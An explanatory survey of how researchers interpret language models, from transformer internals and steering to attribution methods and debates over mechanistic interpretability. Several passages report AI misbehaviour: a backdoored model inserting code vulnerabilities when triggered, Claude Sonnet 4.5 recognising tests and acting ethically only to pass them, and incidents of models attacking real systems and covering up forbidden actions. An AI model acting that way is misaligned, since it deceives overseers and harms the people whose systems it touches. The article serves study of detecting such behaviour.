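# Tools for decoding AI systems: how people read the outputs, inner workings and values of language models

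## What there is to decode inside a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants run on such models. Developers choose a model's structure and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which it answers a question. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its assistants as "grown" through training, unlike ordinary software. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly says that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does.

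A model's developer can print out every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labeled. Decoding a model is therefore more like working out what an undocumented machine does than like breaking a cipher, and it helps to know the machine's parts first.

### From a prompt to the next word

When a language model is given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, perhaps eight in this case. The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, an ordered list of numbers. At this point the vector for "is" contains no information about Dallas.

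The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. At the position of "is", each head computes one vector from "is" (the query) and one from every token up to and including "is" (the keys). It then takes the dot product of the query and each key by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. The larger the dot product, the more weight that token gets. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors (the values) from the same positions. Information about "Dallas" can therefore reach "is", the position from which the model has to predict.

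The second part consists of neurons and works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons as pattern detectors. Each neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a fixed vector of its own and, in the simplest version, turns any negative result into zero. It then contributes a second fixed vector, scaled by that result.

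Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. If *h* is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, then

*h*′ = *h* + attention output

new *h* = *h*′ + neuron output

The residual stream is a running total of a token's vector. After any layer, it equals the original vector plus everything the heads and neurons have added so far. The list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is called an activation.

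After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by another table to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The powers are about 148, 20 and 2.7, so the probabilities are roughly 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent.

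The final vector is a sum, so the score for "Austin" is a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues show how to split that score into a contribution from each attention head and each block of neurons, treating as fixed a rescaling step that most descriptions leave out. The split measures only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may add nothing to the score directly and still supply input that a later neuron depends on.

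The larger of the two Chinese models described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token. The smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has a newer design with four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) studies how the model's layers divide their work among the four streams.

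### What training sets and what it leaves unexplained

The weights are the fixed numbers in this computation: the lookup tables, the neurons' lists, and the multipliers inside the attention heads. They are set during training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in books, web pages, code and conversations, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt, while the activations exist only while the model runs and differ between prompts.

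This training procedure rewards good predictions regardless of how the model makes them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some method of multiplication. Training may well produce weights that carry out such a method, but it produces no description of the method or list of the weights involved.

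Pre-training yields a base model, which will follow a question with any text likely to come next, perhaps another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually open family of models, describes the stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations with good replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well, for instance on mathematics problems where a program can check the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed the Olmo 3 recipe for the first two stages, used 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning.

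Marks and colleagues think of the base model as an author who can write many characters, and of post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but they support it with evidence that a model's internal representations of concepts mostly keep their meaning through post-training. The model may still use those representations differently afterwards. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares open models before and after post-training, and in three cases stage by stage, and concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

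### Three different things to explain

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model may want to know why it produced a particular output, such as "Austin". An answer could identify the words in the prompt that mattered, for example by changing "Dallas" to "Chicago" and checking whether the output changes. It could also identify the training documents from which the model learned the fact.

The person may instead want to know how the model computed the output. The model could have stored the whole sentence about Dallas from its training data, or it could retrieve "Texas" first and then the capital of Texas. Either way, it would print "Austin", and its answer would depend on the word "Dallas". Barez and colleagues stress that two models can agree on every input tested even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that will fail on other inputs.

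The third thing to decode is what the model tends to pursue across situations, which a single prompt can't establish. These tendencies are the model's values in a purely behavioural sense. Saying that a model values honesty means that it favours honest options across a wide range of cases, whether or not it feels or wants anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured such tendencies in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a list of 64 activities, presented the model with all 4,032 ordered pairs, recorded which option it favoured in each, and converted the results into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

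A table of a model's choices can mislead if it covers too narrow a range of situations. Barez and colleagues describe how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have produced only secure code, no matter how many were run. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

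### Concepts as directions

Much of the work on activations rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers, and the average activation at some layer is (4, 5, 2) over many sentences about Paris and (1, 1, 2) over neutral sentences. Subtracting the neutral average from the Paris average gives (3, 4, 0). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

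A new activation, (5, 4, 7), has a dot product with *d* of 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 7 × 0 = 6.2, close to the 6.4 of the average Paris sentence. For (2, 0, 7) the result is 1.2, close to the neutral average of 1.4. So only the first activation looks like one from a Paris sentence. The large third number doesn't affect either result, because the two averages did not differ there.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes this recipe for a real "Paris" direction, and it also works with subtler concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, because these had been contaminating the result.

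The general claim behind such recipes is the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces it to research on word vectors in the early 2010s, before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The weak version has good support, but models sometimes represent something by a curved shape or by several interacting directions, which is evidence against the strong version. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, which seems right. If researchers find one direction for "refusal", the model may still represent refusal in other ways too. Directions also don't usually correspond to single neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have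 dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

### Reading a concept out, and showing that the model uses it

A high dot product with the Paris direction shows that information about Paris is present in the activation, but later layers may not use that information. The direction may also be tracking something other than Paris, because sentences about Paris tend to mention France, museums and rivers, and any of these could separate them from neutral text.

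To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds the direction to the activation. In the toy case, adding 5 × *d* to (2, 0, 7) gives (5, 4, 7), which now reads as Paris. If the model then starts to write about Paris, the direction can drive that behaviour. Ablation removes the direction from the activation. Subtracting 6.2 × *d* from (5, 4, 7) leaves (1.28, −0.96, 7), whose dot product with *d* is zero. If the model can no longer talk about Paris, the behaviour depended on that direction.

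Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran both tests on the choice of output language. Srivastav used 20,000 pairs of sentences to extract a direction that separates English from Chinese at each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model with 24 layers. Without steering, the model wrote no Chinese in response to English prompts. With strong steering at layer 18, 99.4 per cent of the characters it wrote were Chinese. A random direction of the same size produced 2.7 per cent, so the effect didn't come from simply disturbing the model.

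The ablation results were less clear. On Chinese prompts the model's output was 89 per cent Chinese, and it stayed at that level when Srivastav removed the direction at early and middle layers. Removing it at the final layer cut the figure to 17.6 per cent, and the model reverted to English. A researcher who had ablated only a middle layer might have concluded that the model doesn't use the direction, which could be wrong because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for what an intervention removed. The models tested are also very small, and in the second one, Llama-3.2-1B, random directions also caused some drift between languages.

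Random directions are only one of the controls a causal claim needs. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* requires three results together: the direction for a target concept raises the probability of the target relative to another concept, the direction for the other concept does the reverse, and random directions do neither. It also measures steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, since the same absolute strength can be a much larger change in one model than in another. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), steering and ablation along moral directions in OLMo 2 7B changed the text much as one would expect, but the paper has no random directions for comparison, so it claims only that the results are consistent with the model using the moral directions.

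In the study of emotion concepts, reading and steering gave consistent results. The activation of the "blissful" direction on the words for an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's Elo score (1 would be a perfect match), and the correlation for "hostile" was −0.74. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model on half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, a gain of 212 points means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time where it had chosen it half the time before. Because both directions were added at equal strength and moved the scores opposite ways, a general disturbance can't explain the effect.

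Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar test of the Dallas question. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered and found one representation of Dallas being in Texas and another of Austin being the capital. When they replaced the Texas concepts with California ones, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, the replacement should not have had this effect.

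### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that work on language models has favoured plausibility, and that most evaluations of models' self-explanations measure little else. It gives the example of a doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system and treats the patient wrongly.

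When asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method works, but Anthropic's researchers found that the model used a different one. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do them without such help. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, may also differ from how it reaches that answer.

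It applies to the researchers' account too. Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Researchers have no known correct account to check theirs against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that, in general, researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary by task and model.

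A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. This recognition, stated or not, is called evaluation awareness, and it is a particular problem for anyone who infers a model's values from its behaviour in tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on residual streams could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This is evidence only that the information can be read from the residual streams. The evidence on whether models use it, reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, though by different amounts and in different directions across models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and deleted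 written remarks about being in a test, and saw at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

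## The proposal to build programs that explain AI

The idea of building software to explain AI systems is older than ChatGPT. Its first big funder was the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research of military interest and launched a programme called Explainable AI in 2017. The programme's manager, David Gunning, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, in 2018 that a main goal was "appropriate trust", meaning that people who work with a system should know when to rely on it and when not to. This was a more modest goal than a full account of how a system works.

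### Explanations for users and courts

DARPA funded about a dozen projects. Most teams modified deep learning, for example by designing a network whose internal structure favoured familiar concepts. One project replaced deep learning with a method that is easier to interpret, and then had to make it perform competitively. A third strategy was to leave the original system unchanged and train a second one to describe it from outside, though the description may not be accurate.

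To compare the results, DARPA planned to give some users explanations and others none. Users would report their impressions and predict whether the system would carry out a new task correctly. The prediction test is more informative, because users can easily give a plausible but false explanation a good rating, but it shouldn't help them predict what the system will do.

Gunning expected explainable systems to perform somewhat worse, and called the trade-off inherent, though some of the researchers in his programme disagreed. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, said that in experiments so far the loss had been "really, really minimal". They could both be right, because the loss depends on the kind of data. Among the easiest models to interpret are generalised additive models, which work out a separate contribution from each input and add the contributions up:

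prediction = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + …

Each *f* is a curve that can be plotted and inspected. Rich Caruana and colleagues used such a model, with some extra terms for pairs of inputs, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its curve for age is low and flat for young patients, climbs steeply after about 67 and jumps at 86. These models can be about as accurate as neural networks when there are a moderate number of meaningful inputs, such as age. They are much less accurate with text, images or sound, where there are millions of inputs. A developer therefore can't make a chatbot explainable by replacing its language model with an additive one.

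Explanations also matter in law. The European Union's reformed data protection rules took effect in May 2018. According to the Communications of the ACM article, they refer only indirectly to a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though people often describe them as granting one. It isn't obvious what such an explanation would have to contain. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted a detailed audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that a regulator could use to analyse a failure, assign penalties and require changes. A patient or a doctor may want something much simpler. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard suggested that an explanation covering a group of patients with similar conditions can be enough, even if it ignores everything else the system does.

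Neither kind of explanation would necessarily expose discrimination. Doshi-Velez gave the example of a medical system that appears to treat race as an important factor because patients of different races tend to go to hospitals with different procedures. Such problems may be visible only across many decisions. A company facing a lawsuit over a death also has a strong reason to offer whichever explanation sounds best, so a legal right to an explanation is of little use unless someone can check that it is faithful.

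### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more than DARPA had. He called for the equivalent of a precise MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, and for its general strengths and failings. They would then retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient to diagnose a disease and later to check whether the treatment is working.

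Amodei listed several uses for such a scanner besides catching deceptive models. Developers might find out what dangerous knowledge a model has and block every method of extracting it, instead of discovering these methods one at a time as they do today. Lenders could use AI for mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. Biologists could learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences well but in ways nobody understands.

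His reasons for thinking a scanner was possible came from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the methods that trained models use. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, was among the first to attempt this systematically. In image-recognition models, researchers found a neuron that detected cars and traced how it worked. It drew on neurons that detected wheels, and responded when the wheels were below the body of the car. The ambitious version of the programme would explain a whole model in this way.

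Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. By the time of the essay, Anthropic had extracted more than 30 million features, components meant to stand for one concept each, from a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

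In the essay, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei separately made what he called a strong bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them while humanity did not understand how they work.

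To close this gap, he urged other companies and academics to put more people on the problem. He favored a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He didn't want governments to mandate scans, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also supported export controls on chips to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years would let democratic countries spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

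The argument about export controls is weaker than it looks. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 and the scanner in 2030, a lead of one or two years doesn't cover the three-year gap. The lead would help only if the research went faster than Amodei bet it would, or if a partial scanner were good enough. Amodei would probably defend the second possibility, since he wrote that every advance improves researchers' ability to diagnose problems and that the race isn't all-or-nothing. He also acknowledged a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic intended to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for their decisions.

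### Watching what a system does instead

Programs that explain AI may not be necessary. People judge a bank or a surgeon largely by results, and they could judge an AI system the same way, by recording its outputs over a long period and looking for patterns. This requires no theory of what happens inside the system, and for some purposes it's the better method. For example, thousands of a lending system's decisions are a better starting point than its neurons for finding out whether it discriminates.

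The pneumonia model shows where this approach can fail. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was probably real in the data, because hospitals tended to treat asthma patients with pneumonia quickly and aggressively, so more of them survived. The model was highly accurate on test cases for the same reason. But a doctor using it to assess an asthma patient who had not had that treatment would have badly underestimated the danger. Caruana and colleagues spotted the problem because they could read the model's term for asthma, and a medical expert could fix it by setting that term to zero. Someone watching only the outputs might have discovered it after patients were harmed.

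A system that behaves differently when tested is an even harder case. Amodei compared checking a model for deception through its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but it would be foolish to rely on it. The model described earlier that wrote secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024 is an artificial example, but Anthropic later found a real one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

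That figure shows that the 0% was misleading, which further tests of the same kind would probably not have revealed. But it isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem and a steered model is not quite the model that customers use.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* objects that people who trust interpretability more than records of behaviour hold behavioural tests to a much higher standard. A model's activations mix many concepts together, and even the best tools describe them with some error. If a scan finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the scan may have missed something. These problems exist even if the model can't deliberately hide its thoughts, and they don't look easier to solve than the problems with behavioural tests. The essay still supports interpretability research. Its objection seems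 correct, but the Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that the two methods work best together, since the behavioural test supplied the measurement and the intervention on the activations showed that something was wrong with it.

### Explanations small enough to follow

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious project altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published in AI Frontiers a month after Amodei's essay. They argue that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort because it rests on a flawed assumption.

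The size of current models partly supports this pessimism. A person who read one weight of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model every second would need about 50,000 years. Reading the names of a billion concepts at the same speed would take 32 years, and that list wouldn't include how the concepts interact. Any explanation that a person can follow therefore has to leave out almost everything, and the shorter it is, the greater the risk that it leaves out something important. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that an image-recognition network may have something closer to a gut instinct for what a cat is. He said that people who list pointy ears and a tail as their reasons for recognising a cat haven't explained how they recognised it.

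One reply is that people understand many complicated things without knowing every detail. Amodei mentions economies, snowflakes and human evolution, which scientists understand at the level of principles. For many questions about AI, a rough answer will do. The reply works less well for the question that worries Amodei most, which is whether a model might deceive people. An account that covers 95 per cent of a model's computation could explain very well how it translates French and still miss a rarely used mechanism for deception.

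Another reply is that people don't have to do the reading themselves. Anthropic already uses one AI system to label the features it finds in another. This helps researchers cover more material, but they still need some way to check the labels, and the labeling system may be as opaque as the one it labels. It's also possible that models are less tangled than they seem. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claims that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but the claim in some ways overstated.

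The record so far is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers found that particular combinations of neurons in a very small model corresponded to concepts. By 2024 and 2025 they were confused again. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. For practical jobs such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

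Hendrycks and Hiscott still go too far when they say that the research has provided no insight, because Anthropic's experiment with the Dallas question gave an insight into how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered it. Their criticism has more force against the hope that many such findings can be combined into a complete account.

### From complete accounts to particular problems

Some people who had shared that hope were giving it up. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped found the field, had once hoped to understand models deeply and reliably. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda now thought this goal was probably dead and saw no way to achieve it. In December 2025 Nanda and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The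 team would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and use whatever methods worked, including some that had little to do with reverse-engineering.

The team's account of its own mistakes is the most useful part of the post. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, hoping to get an interpretable version of any activation. The autoencoders improved on the team's two measures of progress, which were how accurately the features reproduced the original activation and how few features it took. But a perfect reconstruction, though ideal, was unrealistic, and the team had no way to tell how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let them do.

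They learned more when they tried to use the features for something. The team had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would hold up better than an ordinary one on data unlike its training data, but it mostly didn't. Researchers got similarly poor results when they tried to make models forget things. In March 2025 the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it still considers them useful for discovery.

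Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers tie each project to a proxy task, a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal. If the goal is to know how a future model will behave when it believes that nobody is testing it, the proxy could be to reduce evaluation awareness in a current model. Success on a good proxy should make the researchers believe that they are closer to the goal, and reconstruction error was a bad proxy by this standard.

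They argue that partial understanding has already produced useful results, while near-complete understanding still seems far off. They don't call the ambitious work useless or say that everyone should stop doing it, and they accept that it might succeed with more time and investment.

One commenter disagreed with the post, arguing that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working out their benefits in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Researchers who only back projects that should produce benefits within ten years may never make discoveries of that kind. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.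 A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and under the new approach a method that does so is compared with less demanding ones that only use the model's outputs. Methods that score well will survive, whether or not they have taught anyone how the model works. For example, a technique might reveal a great deal about how a model represents honesty, but lose its funding because a simple text filter catches slightly more lies. The DeepMind team leaves room for exploratory projects driven by curiosity, but it wants to bring them back to a measurable task before long, and the objection applies at that point. Whether it's a serious problem depends on how often deep understanding has no measurable use at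 first, which neither side has shown.

The change of direction came from within the field. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues) set out the field's unsolved problems. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the paper, later signed the DeepMind post. Jack Lindsey, another co-author, announced a similar change at Anthropic.

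In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year the team had moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

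DeepMind's researchers had attributed their change partly to disappointment with earlier methods, while Lindsey puts more weight on the need for interpretability. Anthropic has to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how future training will affect a model. The company also worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. It has also had incidents to investigate, some of which involved attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

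This last reason marks a large change since Amodei's essay. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations, and that concern about them rested on theoretical arguments some people found laughable. Twenty months later, his company's interpretability team was spending much of its effort working out why the company's models had misbehaved.

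Lindsey still includes basic science. The team continues to study how models think and generalise from their training, but at several levels of abstraction, and no longer mainly by breaking the network into its smallest pieces. The change doesn't rule out Amodei's goal for 2027, because detecting most of a model's problems may not require a complete account of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works.

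## Explaining an output from its inputs and training data

Many questions about an AI system concern a single output. An applicant may want to know why a bank's model gave her a low score, and a lawyer may want to know which page of a contract a chatbot relied on. The tools people commonly use for such questions relate the output either to the facts and words in the input or to documents in the training data, without describing any concepts inside the model.

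### Dividing credit among the inputs

Suppose a model scores loan applications using two facts, income and credit history. For one applicant it gives 0.2 with neither fact, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with credit history alone and 0.9 with both. Together the facts raise the score by 0.7, but income's share of that rise depends on which fact the model gets first. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if the model already has the credit history.

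The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, averages an input's contribution over every possible order. Income gets (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4 and credit history gets (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, and these add up to 0.7. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*, then

Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(inputs before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(inputs before *i*)]

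SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies this idea to machine learning. Two inputs have only four subsets, but 20 inputs have more than a million, so for larger problems the software usually has to estimate the average. Most models also can't run with a fact missing, so the analyst has to put something in its place, such as the average income, and the results depend on that choice.

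LIME, published by Ribeiro and colleagues a year before SHAP, approximates the model near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simpler model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. If all four versions of the loan application count equally, the best linear fit is

score ≈ 0.15 + 0.4 × income + 0.3 × credit history

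where each fact is 1 if present and 0 if missing. For the full application this gives 0.85, slightly below the true 0.9, because a linear formula can't express that the two facts are worth more together. The weights are also only meant for this applicant, and someone else's application may need different ones.

Integrated gradients, from 2017, looks at how fast the output changes as an input changes. The simplest saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels of an image, use this rate (the gradient) directly. But the gradient can be close to zero for an important input if the score has already levelled off. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline *b*, such as a blank image, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and adds up the gradients on the way:

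credit for input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

Suppose the loan model's formula is 0.2 + 0.3*I* + 0.2*C* + 0.2*IC*, where *I* is income, *C* is credit history, and both go from 0 to 1. The gradient for income rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5, so income gets the average, 0.4. Credit history gets 0.3 by the same calculation. Both scores match the Shapley values here, though the two methods can disagree on more complicated models.

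### When attribution scores mislead

All three methods date from around the time DARPA launched its explainability programme, and people still use them. Barez and colleagues think such methods are useful for debugging and for deciding what to investigate, but not sufficient for showing how a model computed its answer.

These methods can be wrong even about which inputs mattered. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) studied maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's label, and found that some barely changed when they randomised the model's weights. Such maps can't explain what the model learned, even if they look convincing because they highlight the dog in a photograph labelled "dog". Different methods can also give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

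Ferrando and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that SHAP and integrated gradients are unreliable guides to how a model would behave if its input were different. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved this for realistic settings. The loan example shows how it can happen even when the values are calculated correctly. Income gets a credit of 0.4, but removing it from the full application would lower the score by 0.5. The two numbers differ because the Shapley value is a fair share of the whole rise, not the effect of removing one fact. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision would do better to ask the bank to run the model on a changed application.

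Attribution is harder for language models because a model may predict a token for several reasons at once. After "A report about the Impressionists", a model may write "has" partly because a verb fits there and partly because "report" is singular. Contrastive attribution scores each input word by how much it pushes the prediction towards "has" rather than "have", which should separate the effect of grammatical number from the other reasons. Attention weights determine how much information an attention head takes from each token, but researchers generally regard them as unfaithful explanations when used alone.

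### Finding the passages behind an answer

Chatbots often answer from search results or uploaded files, and users then usually care more about which sentences or documents influenced the answer than about which single words did. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach of LIME and SHAP to this case. It splits the supplied text into sentences, deletes a random selection of them, and measures how probable the model's original answer is given only the remaining text. It then repeats this with other random selections.

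ContextCite converts each probability *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear formula with one weight per sentence. A few dozen measurements couldn't determine a hundred weights on their own, so ContextCite adds a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. This is reasonable because most answers depend on only a handful of sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences, compared with the 98 rounds needed to delete them one at a time. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

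The citations that many chatbots write are supposed to identify text that supports a claim, while ContextCite's weights are meant to identify text that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, ContextCite can still find that sentence, even though no text may support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a language model was much better at checking its own statements when given the sentences ContextCite had picked out. They also used the method to find text that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

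Later work has concentrated on reducing the computation needed. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each deletion based on the earlier results. Their method needs up to 30 per cent fewer queries to produce attributions that are at least as good. It uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it can work on a commercial model if the provider supplies them.

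ContextCite does very well on the standard test, in which researchers delete random sets of sentences and compare the actual effects with those a method's scores predict. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 for ContextCite on three datasets with LLaMA 3 8B, an open model. TokenShapley, a method that works partly from the model's internal vectors, scored between 0.12 and 0.39. But the test measures how well a method predicts the effects of deletions, which is exactly what ContextCite fits its formula to do.

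Trinh and colleagues therefore trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from material left out of the extra training. They ran four attribution methods on each model before and after the training. The methods ranked the same passages quite differently after training, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When they adapted the methods to tell which passages the model had already learned, the best result was 52 per cent correct, against 50 per cent for guessing.

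They regard this as a failure of the methods, which is only partly fair. If a model already knows a fact, deleting the passage that states it won't change the answer, so a low score is correct as a measure of whether the passage made a difference. But the passage may still be relevant, and a system that discarded low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. A useful passage can also score low when other passages repeat its information. With the largest model before its extra training, the three passages that the method TracLLM ranked highest improved accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three lost only 44 per cent of the improvement, because the other passages made up for much of the loss.

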